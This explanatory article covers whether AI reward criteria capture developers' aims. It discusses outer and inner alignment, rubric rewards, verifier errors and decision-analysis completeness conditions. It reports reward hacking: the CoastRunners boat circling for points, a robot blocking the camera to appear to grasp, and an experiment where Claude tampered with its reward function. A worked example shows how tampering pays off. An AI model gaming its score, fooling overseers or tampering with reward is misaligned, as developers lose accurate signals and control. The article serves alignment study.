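# Whether an AI system's reward criteria capture what its developers want

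## How developers tell an AI system what to aim for

Developers of modern AI systems mostly let a system try things, score the results, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than programming each action. Many game-playing programs and robots learn this way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn this way in the later stages of their training.

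Developers must decide what earns the system a high score. Whatever they write down or encode to do this makes up the system's *stated criteria*. The *developers' aims* are what they want from the system, including things that nobody has said and that they would recognise only on seeing them. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, uses "specification" for the task of conveying to a machine what its designers want. This is fairly easy when the machine only has to pick out the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light. For many other tasks, the designers cannot express their intention in exact mathematical language, so they settle for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what they want.

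### Policy, reward and training

Training changes the *policy*, the system's way of choosing what to do in each situation. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) define it as a mapping from perceived states to actions. The policy for a very simple game could be a lookup table with one move for each position. In a large language model, it is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The model usually picks among these partly at random, so the same question can get quite different answers. Training depends on that variety because it compares better attempts with worse ones.

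A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods that change the policy to make that number larger. In each round, roughly, the policy attempts a task several times and the reward function scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make what the policy did in the better attempts more probable and what it did in the worse ones less probable. The next round starts from the changed policy. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way on about 20,000 medical questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's score with the average of the 16.

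The score is the only information the training program receives about the quality of an attempt. If two answers to the same question both score 0.8, one because it is good and the other because it happens to contain the right phrases, the program reinforces them equally.

### Three ways to state the criteria

The most direct way to tell an AI system what to aim for is to write its reward function by hand. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug from one place to another. The designers want the mug to arrive within a certain time, without the robot breaking it or anything else. They might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula is sensible, but it has no term for the mug's contents, so it doesn't penalise the robot for delivering the mug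 upside down.

Hand-written rules suit some tasks well. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and return 1 or 0. For computer code, a program can run a set of tests. Nobody has an equally short rule for identifying a good summary, sound medical advice, or even a backflip.

The second approach is to learn the reward from human comparisons, and the backflip comes from an early experiment with it. In Rudner and Toner's account, people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of judgements the robot could do one, though nobody had written a formula for it. Developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes as a model of human preferences that acts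 as the reward function.

Getting from choices to numbers takes a little mathematics. The standard tool, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its chapter on the subject, is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to two outputs. The model then assumes that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

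If the two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A leads by one point and about 88 per cent if A leads by two. Developers adjust the reward model until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the model then scores new outputs without human review. This process encodes the developers' criteria without their writing them down, and nobody can read the criteria from the reward model's parameters. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to rely on superficial features, such as response length, formatting quirks or the biases of the people who compared the outputs.

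The third way goes back to writing criteria down, but in ordinary language, and leaves the marking to another model. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one task, each of which an answer either meets or does not. The *verifier* is the model or program that makes that judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, a program checks the criteria that come down to matching the response against a known target, and a language model judges those that require an understanding of the wording. In its simplest form, which Gunjal and colleagues use, the reward is

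score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Checking a mathematics answer against the known solution is then just a rubric with a single criterion.

A rubric for a medical question might have three criteria: the answer should name the right drug (weight 5), give the dose (weight 3) and advise the patient to see a doctor (weight 2). An answer that names the right drug and advises the patient to see a doctor, but leaves out the dose, scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2), or 0.7. If the answer also falsely said that the drug is safe to take with alcohol, it would still score 0.7, because it would still meet the same two criteria.

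Someone who foresees the problem can add a criterion for it. Gunjal and colleagues use "pitfall criteria", such as that the response avoids misinformation. With a fourth criterion like this at weight 5, the original answer would score 12/15, or 0.8, and the one with the false sentence 7/15, or about 0.47. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with negative weights for undesirable properties, and the arithmetic is the same. Both versions require someone to think of the criterion first. In Gunjal and colleagues' work, a language model wrote the criteria, between 7 and 20 for each question, based on a reference answer.

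A rubric covers one task, while a *behaviour document* is a developer's written account of how its model should act in general. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its own a constitution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. A rubric spells out, for a particular question, the qualities that a constitution has identified in advance as mattering.

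These documents contain examples, values and reasons as well as rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes firm limits that no user can lift, defaults that users may change, and short examples of good and bad answers to difficult requests. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. Anthropic made a similar change in January 2026, replacing a list of standalone principles with a longer text that explains the reasons behind them.

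A behaviour document does not score responses, so developers have to convert it into training material. Anthropic has Claude do part of this work. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations where the document might be relevant, to write responses in line with its values, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions on the results. Other companies have adopted parts of this approach. Shan and Shao report that DeepSeek used rubrics for hard-to-verify tasks when training its V4 model, and that the developers of GLM-5 set criteria for chat such as creativity and coherence. Companies often document these practices only in part.

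### From aims to behaviour

All of these methods have the same four stages. Developers start with aims and turn them into stated criteria, some procedure turns the criteria into a measured score, and training turns the score into learned behaviour. Rudner and Toner describe three similar levels: the "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is what the designer builds in, and the "revealed specification" is what the system then does. Measurement needs its own stage because a rubric's criteria can be sound even when the marking is wrong.

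The criteria can omit something the developers care about, as with the false sentence in the medical case. Rudner and Toner give the real example of a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, which in effect rewarded resemblance to past hires. As an unintended result, the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner say such gaps are hard to avoid partly because some aims are too complex for a simple formula and designers do not foresee every situation. OpenAI does not expect explicit rules ever to capture everything important about a model's behaviour. *Outer alignment* is the question of how well the stated criteria match the developers' aims.

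The score can also be wrong because the verifier misjudges whether a response meets the criteria. If the medical answer tells the patient to take "the usual dose" and the verifier counts that as giving the dose, the score rises to 1.0, but the patient still does not know how much to take. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate verifiers agreed with the majority vote of three stronger models on whether a response met a criterion. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge, agreed in about 83 per cent of medical cases and 76 per cent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and more expensive model, reached 92 per cent in both. People make this kind of mistake too. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the people watching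 to be holding the object.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish verifier errors from gaps in the rubric. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can reduce verifier errors by buying a better verifier, but this won't fill gaps in the rubric. Even a perfectly accurate verifier would not take marks off the medical answer for its false sentence under the original three criteria, because it would only check that the answer names the drug, omits the dose and recommends a doctor.

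That leaves the step from score to behaviour. Even with perfect criteria and perfect marking, the trained policy may not do what the score rewarded. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec:

- Training can lag behind the latest version of the document.
- It can teach something inconsistent with the document by accident.
- It can never cover every situation that comes up in real use.
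- A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently somewhere new.

The last of these is closest to what researchers call *inner alignment*, the match between the stated criteria and what the trained system actually pursues. Anthropic likewise tells readers of its constitution to keep in mind a gap between intention and reality.

A bad answer is not by itself evidence that the criteria were incomplete, because these failures can look identical from the outside. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient something false. The rubric used in training may have had no criterion about false statements, in which case the developer would have to rewrite it. The criterion may have been there but the verifier kept missing violations, in which case the developer would have to replace the verifier. Or everything may have worked in training, but the patient asked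 about a drug that never came up there, in which case the developer would have to extend the training questions.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case in which there is little doubt that the choice of reward was the step that failed. The experiment used CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers wanted to measure how well reinforcement learning systems did at racing games, and they used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

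The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The game counted the points correctly, and the agent had learned very well how to get them, but the chosen criterion left out finishing. Researchers call this kind of result *reward hacking*, meaning that a system raises its score in a way that does not serve, or harms, the developers' aims. Clark and Amodei thought the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game but saw a more general problem. Developers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure, which often works well but sometimes does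 not.

The researchers suggested three remedies. The agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. It could train on many similar games and learn the common-sense idea that the goal of a race is to finish. Or people could rate its attempts, and perhaps a very small amount of this feedback would have stopped the circling. But raters can penalize circling only after the agent starts doing it, and the researchers themselves found the fault by training the agent and watching it.

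That was good enough for a boat in a video game, but Rudner and Toner worry more about errors that tests miss and that appear only after a long time or once a system is widely used. The people who chose the reward for CoastRunners were not careless. Before training, they had the game, its scoring rules and a reasonable assumption about how the score related to the race. How could they have known then that their criteria left something out?

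## What outer alignment means, and why the definition is disputed

To judge whether the CoastRunners reward left something out, we need a standard for what a reward should contain. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) proposed one when it introduced the terms outer and inner alignment. It defines outer alignment as a match between the *loss function* and the goal the programmers had in mind. A loss function is roughly a reward function with the sign reversed, since training tries to make the loss small.

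They defined inner alignment more narrowly than many researchers do today. Training might produce a model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, which they called a *mesa-optimiser*. Programmers write the search in a traditional chess program, whereas a mesa-optimiser would acquire both its search and its objective during training. Inner alignment meant that this acquired objective matched the loss function. Hubinger stressed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the two can differ. Many researchers now use "inner alignment" in the broader sense given earlier, so that they don't first have to establish whether a system runs a search inside.

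### What the definitions require

"Matches the goal" is vague. Write S(π) for the average score that the stated criteria give to a policy π, and H(π) for how good the developers would judge its results to be. One could require S and H to be equal for every policy, but that asks for too much. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI systems might fail catastrophically, point out that if

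S(π) = a × H(π) + b, with a > 0,

then the two measures rank all policies in the same order and have the same best policies. Marking a rubric out of 100 instead of 1 changes every score and makes no difference to which answer wins. Looser matches may be good enough too, and the 2019 wording does not settle how loose they can be.

Hubinger gave a sharper definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", are aligned with people's intentions. Roughly, such models aim at things people would not judge to be bad or dangerous, though they may still make mistakes. In the notation above, every policy with the highest possible S must be acceptable to the developers.

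The word "all" makes Hubinger's test demanding. Suppose the mug-carrying robot can follow one of three policies. Carrying the mug upright and slowly scores 7, carrying it upright and quickly scores 10, and carrying it upside down and quickly also scores 10. A developer might train the robot once, get the upright, quick policy and be satisfied. The formula still fails the test, because an unacceptable policy also gets the highest score.

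Hubinger uses "perfect training and infinite data" to mean that a model gives the best-scoring response to everything it ever encounters, including after release. A model that does well in training but badly on unfamiliar inputs is not optimal in this sense, so its failure does not count against the objective. Hubinger therefore classes a model that deceives its trainers as a failure of inner alignment. He classes a model trained to make as many paperclips as possible as a failure of outer alignment, because more data would not make that a good objective.

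The definition assumes perfect training, which no real training run achieves. The argument for using it anyway is that developers keep their objectives while their training methods improve, and a reward that gives good results with today's methods may stop doing so when a better method pushes the score higher. If even the best-scoring policies are acceptable, a method that reaches the maximum score will not produce bad behaviour.

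### Tic-tac-toe

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who once found these concepts appealing, came to think that hardly any real objective could meet the definition. Tic-tac-toe was the test case in one exchange. Suppose the reward is +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins, and 0 otherwise. If the developers want X to win in as few moves as possible, the reward omits something, because a quick win and a slow one both earn +1. But the reward seems to cover everything if they only want a system that plays the game well.

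Turner objected that on a physical computer, other models would also get a perfect score. One could overwrite the stored reward with +1, or repeatedly show itself a winning board, without really playing the game. Another could play perfectly throughout training and then kill everyone once in use. The tic-tac-toe reward is therefore not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition. Yet nobody has this trouble in practice when training a program to play tic-tac-toe, and Turner concluded that the definition was at fault.

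Hubinger's definition addresses part of this. A model that began losing games after release would not be optimal, because unlimited data includes those games. But a model that kept winning while doing damage elsewhere would still have a perfect score, because the reward depends only on the board.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that no physical reward can be outer aligned in a literal sense. Some device has to produce the reward, and an agent with enough ways to act on the world could increase its reward by tampering with the device. A penalty for tampering does not help if the agent cares about its total reward over a long period. Suppose an honest agent earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps. A tampering agent loses 50 points per step for the first ten steps while it rewrites the device, then awards itself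 100 points per step for the remaining 990. It ends with 98,500 points, compared with the honest agent's 1,000.

This argument applies only if the agent can reach the device. A program that can only output the number of a square on the board can't rewrite its reward or harm anyone, so the tic-tac-toe reward is fine for it. The same reward would fail for a robot with access to the computer that keeps the score. So the definition is usable only once someone has specified which policies are feasible, and for a general-purpose agent that list is very long.

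### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

Turner also objects, more basically, that a reward function is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a goal. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) deals mainly with policy-gradient methods, which make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then try to press the button itself, since its past decisions were about rubbish and training strengthened those decisions.

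Turner also argues in the essay that reward does not express how good an outcome is. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer gives the treat because of what the dog will learn from it, not because lifted paws are valuable. Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described a related puzzle about two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people and animals: it should be simple enough for innate signals to supply, and it should also be what they are trying to achieve.

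Turner argues that a flawed reward can still produce a good system. In one example, a person watches through one-way glass as an AI system solves mazes, each with a gold coin at the end, and rewards it when it appears to have reached the coin. The reward has two flaws. A convincing video screen in place of the window could fool the person, and the rewards would have been the same if the person had meant to reward touching any metal disc. Turner argues that neither flaw matters if the system comes to seek gold coins, and only gold coins, in every realistic situation, because the system is then not looking for ways to earn reward. Turner wrote this case as a dialogue with an imagined Hubinger, and the real Hubinger called it a reasonable representation of his views. The imagined Hubinger grants that the flaws are technically harmless if training produces the gold-coin system. But he expects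 that developers would in reality need more varied rewards to get it, and he thinks they should worry about ways to fool the person.

Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to do the task, so training will tend to favour it. Turner's essay answers this type of argument with the example of a robot that gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, where the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that real rewards rarely match the goal so exactly. When people rate a system's answers, it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest than by working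 out which is best, and that difference can affect what training favours. Steven Byrnes agreed in the comments that this matters but said other features of a training method could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

Whether reward is a system's target also depends on the type of algorithm. Some systems predict the reward of possible actions and choose the action with the highest prediction, so it is natural to call reward their target. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the dispute, credits the writer Gwern with the view that this holds for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

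Each side has made some concessions. In a passage that Turner quotes in the essay on outer and inner alignment, Hubinger says the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to assume that developers would look for a loss function that matches their aims and train a model to optimise it. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He still does not expect ordinary training to produce a system that puts the reward signal first. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

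That is decent evidence against routine tampering by the models of that time, but little evidence about milder forms of reward-seeking, such as writing whatever a grader is likely to approve of. A model aiming for a high rating may produce the same text as one that writes pleasing answers out of habit.

### What a developer would have to check

The dispute affects how many outcomes the stated criteria must score correctly. If a system may come to pursue its score, the criteria must be right about every outcome it could bring about, because it might seek out the ones they score incorrectly.

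The criteria need not be exact. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if S and H use the same scale and never differ by more than ε for any feasible policy, the policy with the highest S falls short of the best achievable H by at most 2ε. This is because the policy the developers would like best has an S at most ε below its H. The policy with the highest S scores at least as high on S, and its own H is at most ε below its S. For example, if the errors are at most 3 points on a 100-point scale, the top-scoring policy's H is at most 6 points below the best achievable.

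The difficulty is in "any feasible policy", which includes policies nobody has seen. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error that looks small on tested examples can be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. Christiano, commenting on a draft of Turner's second essay, asked for a weaker condition than a match everywhere. Under his condition, reward has to track what people want closely enough, across the situations the system can reach, that the system cannot predict where the two diverge.

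If reward only shapes the system, a developer can concentrate on behaviour that occurs in training, because a score for something the system never does changes no parameters. Turner also suggests that early and middle training matter most, since a highly capable system could later interfere with its own updates. Daniel Ziegler's working definition, reported in Turner's essay, falls somewhere between the two camps. For Ziegler, outer alignment roughly means that developers can grade every possible training situation that the AI system can understand.

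The medical rubric has no criterion about false statements, so an answer that adds a falsehood about alcohol can still get full marks. That is enough for the rubric to fail Hubinger's definition. A developer who agreed with Turner would also want to know whether the model ever writes such answers in training. If it never does, the missing criterion has not affected what the model learned.

Turner's view makes the developer's job smaller, but by less than it first appears. Training changes what the system does, so nobody can list in advance the behaviour that will occur. The boat-racing agent, for example, found its lagoon during training, and its reward was bad on either view. The developer also still has to find out what the network has learned from the rewards it received, which can't be done by reading the criteria more carefully.

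### Deciding what failed

Even someone who doubts that real systems maximise reward can use Hubinger's definition to diagnose a failure, by asking whether a perfect optimiser of the same criteria would have done the same thing. If it would have, or could have without losing any score, the criteria are at fault. If not, the developer should look at the training or the scoring.

Asking the question also keeps developers from blaming every failure on an omission. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The mug robot's formula omits the mug's contents, but this is harmless if the robot's gripper cannot turn a mug over and never tips one enough to spill. The omission becomes a defect when at least one policy that gets the highest score is unacceptable. Even then, they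 add, the defect only makes failure possible, because the trained system may never find that policy, or another safeguard may block it.

The boat race is a specification failure by this test, since a perfect maximiser of points would have had no reason to give up a higher score to finish the race. The medical rubric is a less obvious case. A perfect optimiser of its original three criteria would name the drug, give the dose and recommend a doctor, but it would score the same with or without the falsehood, so we cannot say whether it would have lied.

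With a different ending, the gold-coin story illustrates a learning failure. Every maze in training had a single gold coin, and the system learned to go for any shiny disc. In a new maze with a silver coin near the entrance and a gold one at the end, it goes for the silver. The person behind the glass would have rewarded only the gold, so a perfect optimiser would have walked past the silver coin. Rewriting the criterion would not help here, and the developer instead needs training mazes that contain both coins.

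The reward criterion only partly explains why the robot put its hand between the camera and the object. The reward came from people who judged the robot on video. If they could not tell a real grasp from a fake one, both earned the same approval, and the criterion was at fault because a perfect optimiser could have done either. But the criterion did not favour the fake grasp, so something about the learning must explain why the robot settled on it, presumably that blocking a camera is easier to learn than picking something up. A second camera might have solved the problem by letting people score the two differently. Starting the robot from demonstrations of real grasps might also have solved it, without changing the criterion.

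Because of cases like this, Christiano doubts that one can sort a system's parts into outer and inner alignment. He uses the terms mostly for a two-step plan in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. Someone not following that plan can still ask what the criteria rewarded, but should not expect every failure to have a single cause.

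Developers have no perfect optimiser to consult, but they can partly test the reward criteria by scoring the bad behaviour against the best acceptable behaviour anyone can think of. If the acceptable behaviour scores higher, a perfect optimiser would not have chosen the bad behaviour, although it might have chosen a worse one. If the bad behaviour scores at least as high, the criteria are suspect, and they are certainly defective if no acceptable behaviour could score higher. This comparison takes a few minutes for a single medical answer, but for an agent that works for days with access to other people's computers, the best acceptable behaviour may be hard to describe.

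## What it would mean for a set of criteria to be complete

Comparing a bad result with the best acceptable one tests the criteria on one case at a time. Decision analysis, the study of choices in which people care about several things at once, has a more general test. Analysts in this field help decide, for example, where to put an airport or a power plant. They must list what matters before they can compare sites, so they need a way to tell whether the list is good enough.

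### Three conditions on a list of criteria

Bernard Roy (1996), in *Coherent Criterion Family and Decision Aiding in the Description Problematic*, holds that no set rule can produce the right criteria automatically, but that any list should meet three logical conditions. Słowiński (2018), in *Basic notions of Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding/Making*, puts them in symbols. Write gᵢ(a) for how well option a does on criterion i. Write a ≻ b if the people deciding think a is better than b, and a ~ b if they think the two are equally good. A list of criteria is then

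- *exhaustive* if a ~ b whenever gᵢ(a) = gᵢ(b) for every i;
- *monotonic* if c ≻ b whenever a ≻ b and gᵢ(c) ≥ gᵢ(a) for every i;
- *non-redundant* if removing any criterion would make the list fail one of the other two conditions.

If a set of criteria is exhaustive, two options that tie on every criterion are equally good, however else they differ. If the criteria are monotonic, an option that does at least as well as option A on every criterion beats everything that A beats. Non-redundancy mostly keeps the list short, but it also prevents double counting. If a rubric had one item for naming the right drug and another for naming the correct medicine, a response would earn points twice for the same merit.

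Exhaustiveness is the condition closest to what people mean by "complete". It amounts to saying that the developers' judgement of an outcome depends only on how the outcome does on the criteria:

H(a) = f(g₁(a), …, gₙ(a)) for some function f.

The condition places no limits on f, so a list can be exhaustive while nobody knows how to weigh its items.

Roy's conditions apply to the list as a whole, while those in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) apply to each measure separately. They require a measure to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The medical rubric's criterion about giving the dose is ambiguous, because two careful graders could disagree about whether "the usual dose" counts. Amazon's résumé tool used an indirect measure, because it rewarded resemblance to past hires.

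### Two medical answers that tie

Suppose answer A meets all three of the medical rubric's original criteria: the right drug, the dose and the advice to see a doctor. Answer B is identical except that it adds the false sentence about alcohol. The answers tie on every criterion, but no developer would call them equally good, so the rubric is not exhaustive. One such pair is enough to prove this because exhaustiveness is a claim about every pair. For the same reason, checking a thousand pairs without finding a counterexample would not prove that a rubric is exhaustive.

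Answer C leaves out the dose but contains nothing false. B does at least as well as C on every criterion and better on one, yet most doctors would rather the patient read C. Słowiński calls this an "inversion of dominance" and says it happens because criteria that people find hard to express are missing.

Roy describes another symptom, which he calls utility dependence, in which people cannot say which result on one criterion is better until they know the result on another. For example, giving an exact dose improves an answer that names the right drug, but it may do harm in an answer that names the wrong one, because the patient is more likely to take the drug. In what Roy calls the constructive approach, which uses criteria to help people work out their preferences, this dependence is a sign that a criterion is missing. In this example, the missing criterion might be the harm to a patient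 who followed the advice.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, built many pairs like A and B. They took a language model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80 per cent of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

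These were ties in the total score, which is weaker evidence than a tie on every criterion. Under the three-criterion rubric, an answer that only names the drug gets 5 points out of 10, and so does one that only gives a dose and recommends a doctor, although they meet none of the same criteria. Such a coincidence is less likely in Farrow and colleagues' pairs, since the two versions differ by one error. The grader could also have overlooked an error that the rubric did cover, but when Farrow and colleagues regraded part of the data with two other models, ties were still the most common result. In a separate experiment, they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent, so missing criteria explain a good part of the problem.

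### Four different defects

People call criteria incomplete for at least four different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

A missing aim is what the pair of answers exposed. The rubric has nothing about false statements, and the developer has to add something.

A list of criteria can include every aim and still give some of them the wrong weight. The rubric gives 3 points for the dose and 2 for advising a doctor. For a patient with chest pain, a developer might think seeing a doctor matters ten times as much as the dose. The developer would have to change the weights, because adding criteria would not help.

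Poor measurement means the criterion is right but the verifier applies it wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases in which a verifier marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In about a third of these cases, the criterion had two requirements and the verifier gave credit for meeting only one.

Criteria are too narrow in scope when they work in the situations their writers had in mind but someone uses them elsewhere. A rubric for adult patients may be exhaustive for adults but miss that a child's dose depends on weight. Economists similarly call a contract complete if it covers every situation that could arise. Roy's conditions also apply only to a given set of options, so a list that is exhaustive today can stop being so when a system gains a new ability. The mug robot's formula was harmless while the gripper could not tip a mug,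 but it would become defective if the robot got a better gripper.

A better verifier cannot fill gaps in a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs confirm. When they trained a model with a strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original. Judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4 per cent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct.

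The defects also differ in how much harm they do. *Checking the Checkers* reports that negating a rubric's criteria, so that it rewarded the opposite of what its writers wanted, cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9. Leaving criteria out did more gradual damage. An omission can still be serious if it concerns something like a hundredfold overdose, so the number of missing criteria is a poor guide to how bad a rubric is.

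### The right list with the wrong weights

Decision analysts treat weighing criteria as a separate job from listing them. In Keeney (1975), *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, the simplest formula for combining n measures needs n functions, one to convert each measure into a value, and n constants to set the measures' relative importance. The analyst has to get all of these by questioning the decision-maker.

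Keeney worked with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, using two measures. The first was the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have in stock, and the second was the percentage of blood that passed its legal limit of 21 days before anyone used it. Even if these two measures cover everything that matters, the nurse can't work out how much to order from them alone, because ordering more blood improves the first and worsens the second. Someone still has to decide how much wasted blood is worth accepting to avoid a shortage.

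Sometimes no set of weights can reproduce a person's preferences. In an example of Słowiński's, a buyer compares cars on fuel consumption, price and comfort. Between two cars that cost 90, the buyer prefers the one with consumption 9 and comfort 9 to the one with 5 and 5. Between two cars with the same figures that cost 50, the buyer prefers the one with 5 and 5. In a weighted sum, price cancels out within each pair, so the first choice requires four points of comfort to outweigh four points of consumption, and the second requires the reverse. The three criteria may cover everything this buyer cares about, but a rubric that adds up points would still get one of the choices wrong.

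### When the score and the aims rank policies alike

A stronger requirement than exhaustiveness is that the score rank policies in the same order as the developers would. The score S and the developers' judgement H are *equivalent* if, for any two policies π and π′, S(π) > S(π′) exactly when H(π) > H(π′). Training that raises an equivalent score always improves the policy in the developers' judgement, however far the training goes.

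Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a slightly weaker condition. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

S(π) > S(π′) and H(π) < H(π′),

and *unhackable* if there is no such pair. An unhackable score may treat two policies as equal when one is better, but it never puts the worse one ahead.

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a fixed number of points for each room it cleans. The table compares what each room is worth to the owner with the points the robot gets for it.

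| Worth to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Robot's points | Every room on the list? | Pair in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, against kitchen alone |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | Attic alone, against bedroom and kitchen |

In the second row, the list includes every room and only the weights are wrong. The robot gets 2 points for cleaning both the attic and the bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but the owner values the attic and bedroom together at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. In the third row, the list omits the kitchen, but the score is still unhackable because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that earns points.

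An unhackable reward can still fail to capture what the owner wants. The robot in the third row gets the highest score whether or not it cleans the kitchen. If a dirty kitchen is unacceptable, this reward fails Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, which requires every policy with the highest score to be acceptable. A reward that gives every policy the same score, which Skalse and colleagues call *trivial*, is also unhackable, but the robot can't learn anything from it.

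The table also assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act partly at random, as language models do, the score can rank a worse policy above a better one. In the third row, cleaning the attic one day in ten and otherwise doing nothing averages 0.1 points and is worth 0.1 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns no points and is worth 1. In the first row, cleaning the attic every day scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen nine days in ten scores 0.9 and is worth 1.8.

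Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all those that choose actions with some probability, two reward functions can be unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises one and lowers the other, only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them scores every policy equally. A policy's average score is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy takes it. Small changes in those frequencies can go in many directions, and each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that score close to the maximum, because there is still room among them for small changes in every direction.

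With a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the developers' true reward. They find it by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so at the first tie the reward has lost one distinction without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this proof. With only two policies, a reward can only match the developers' ranking, reverse it, or make the policies tie, and the tie is trivial because there is nothing else to rank. The guarantee therefore needs at least three policies that differ in more than one way.

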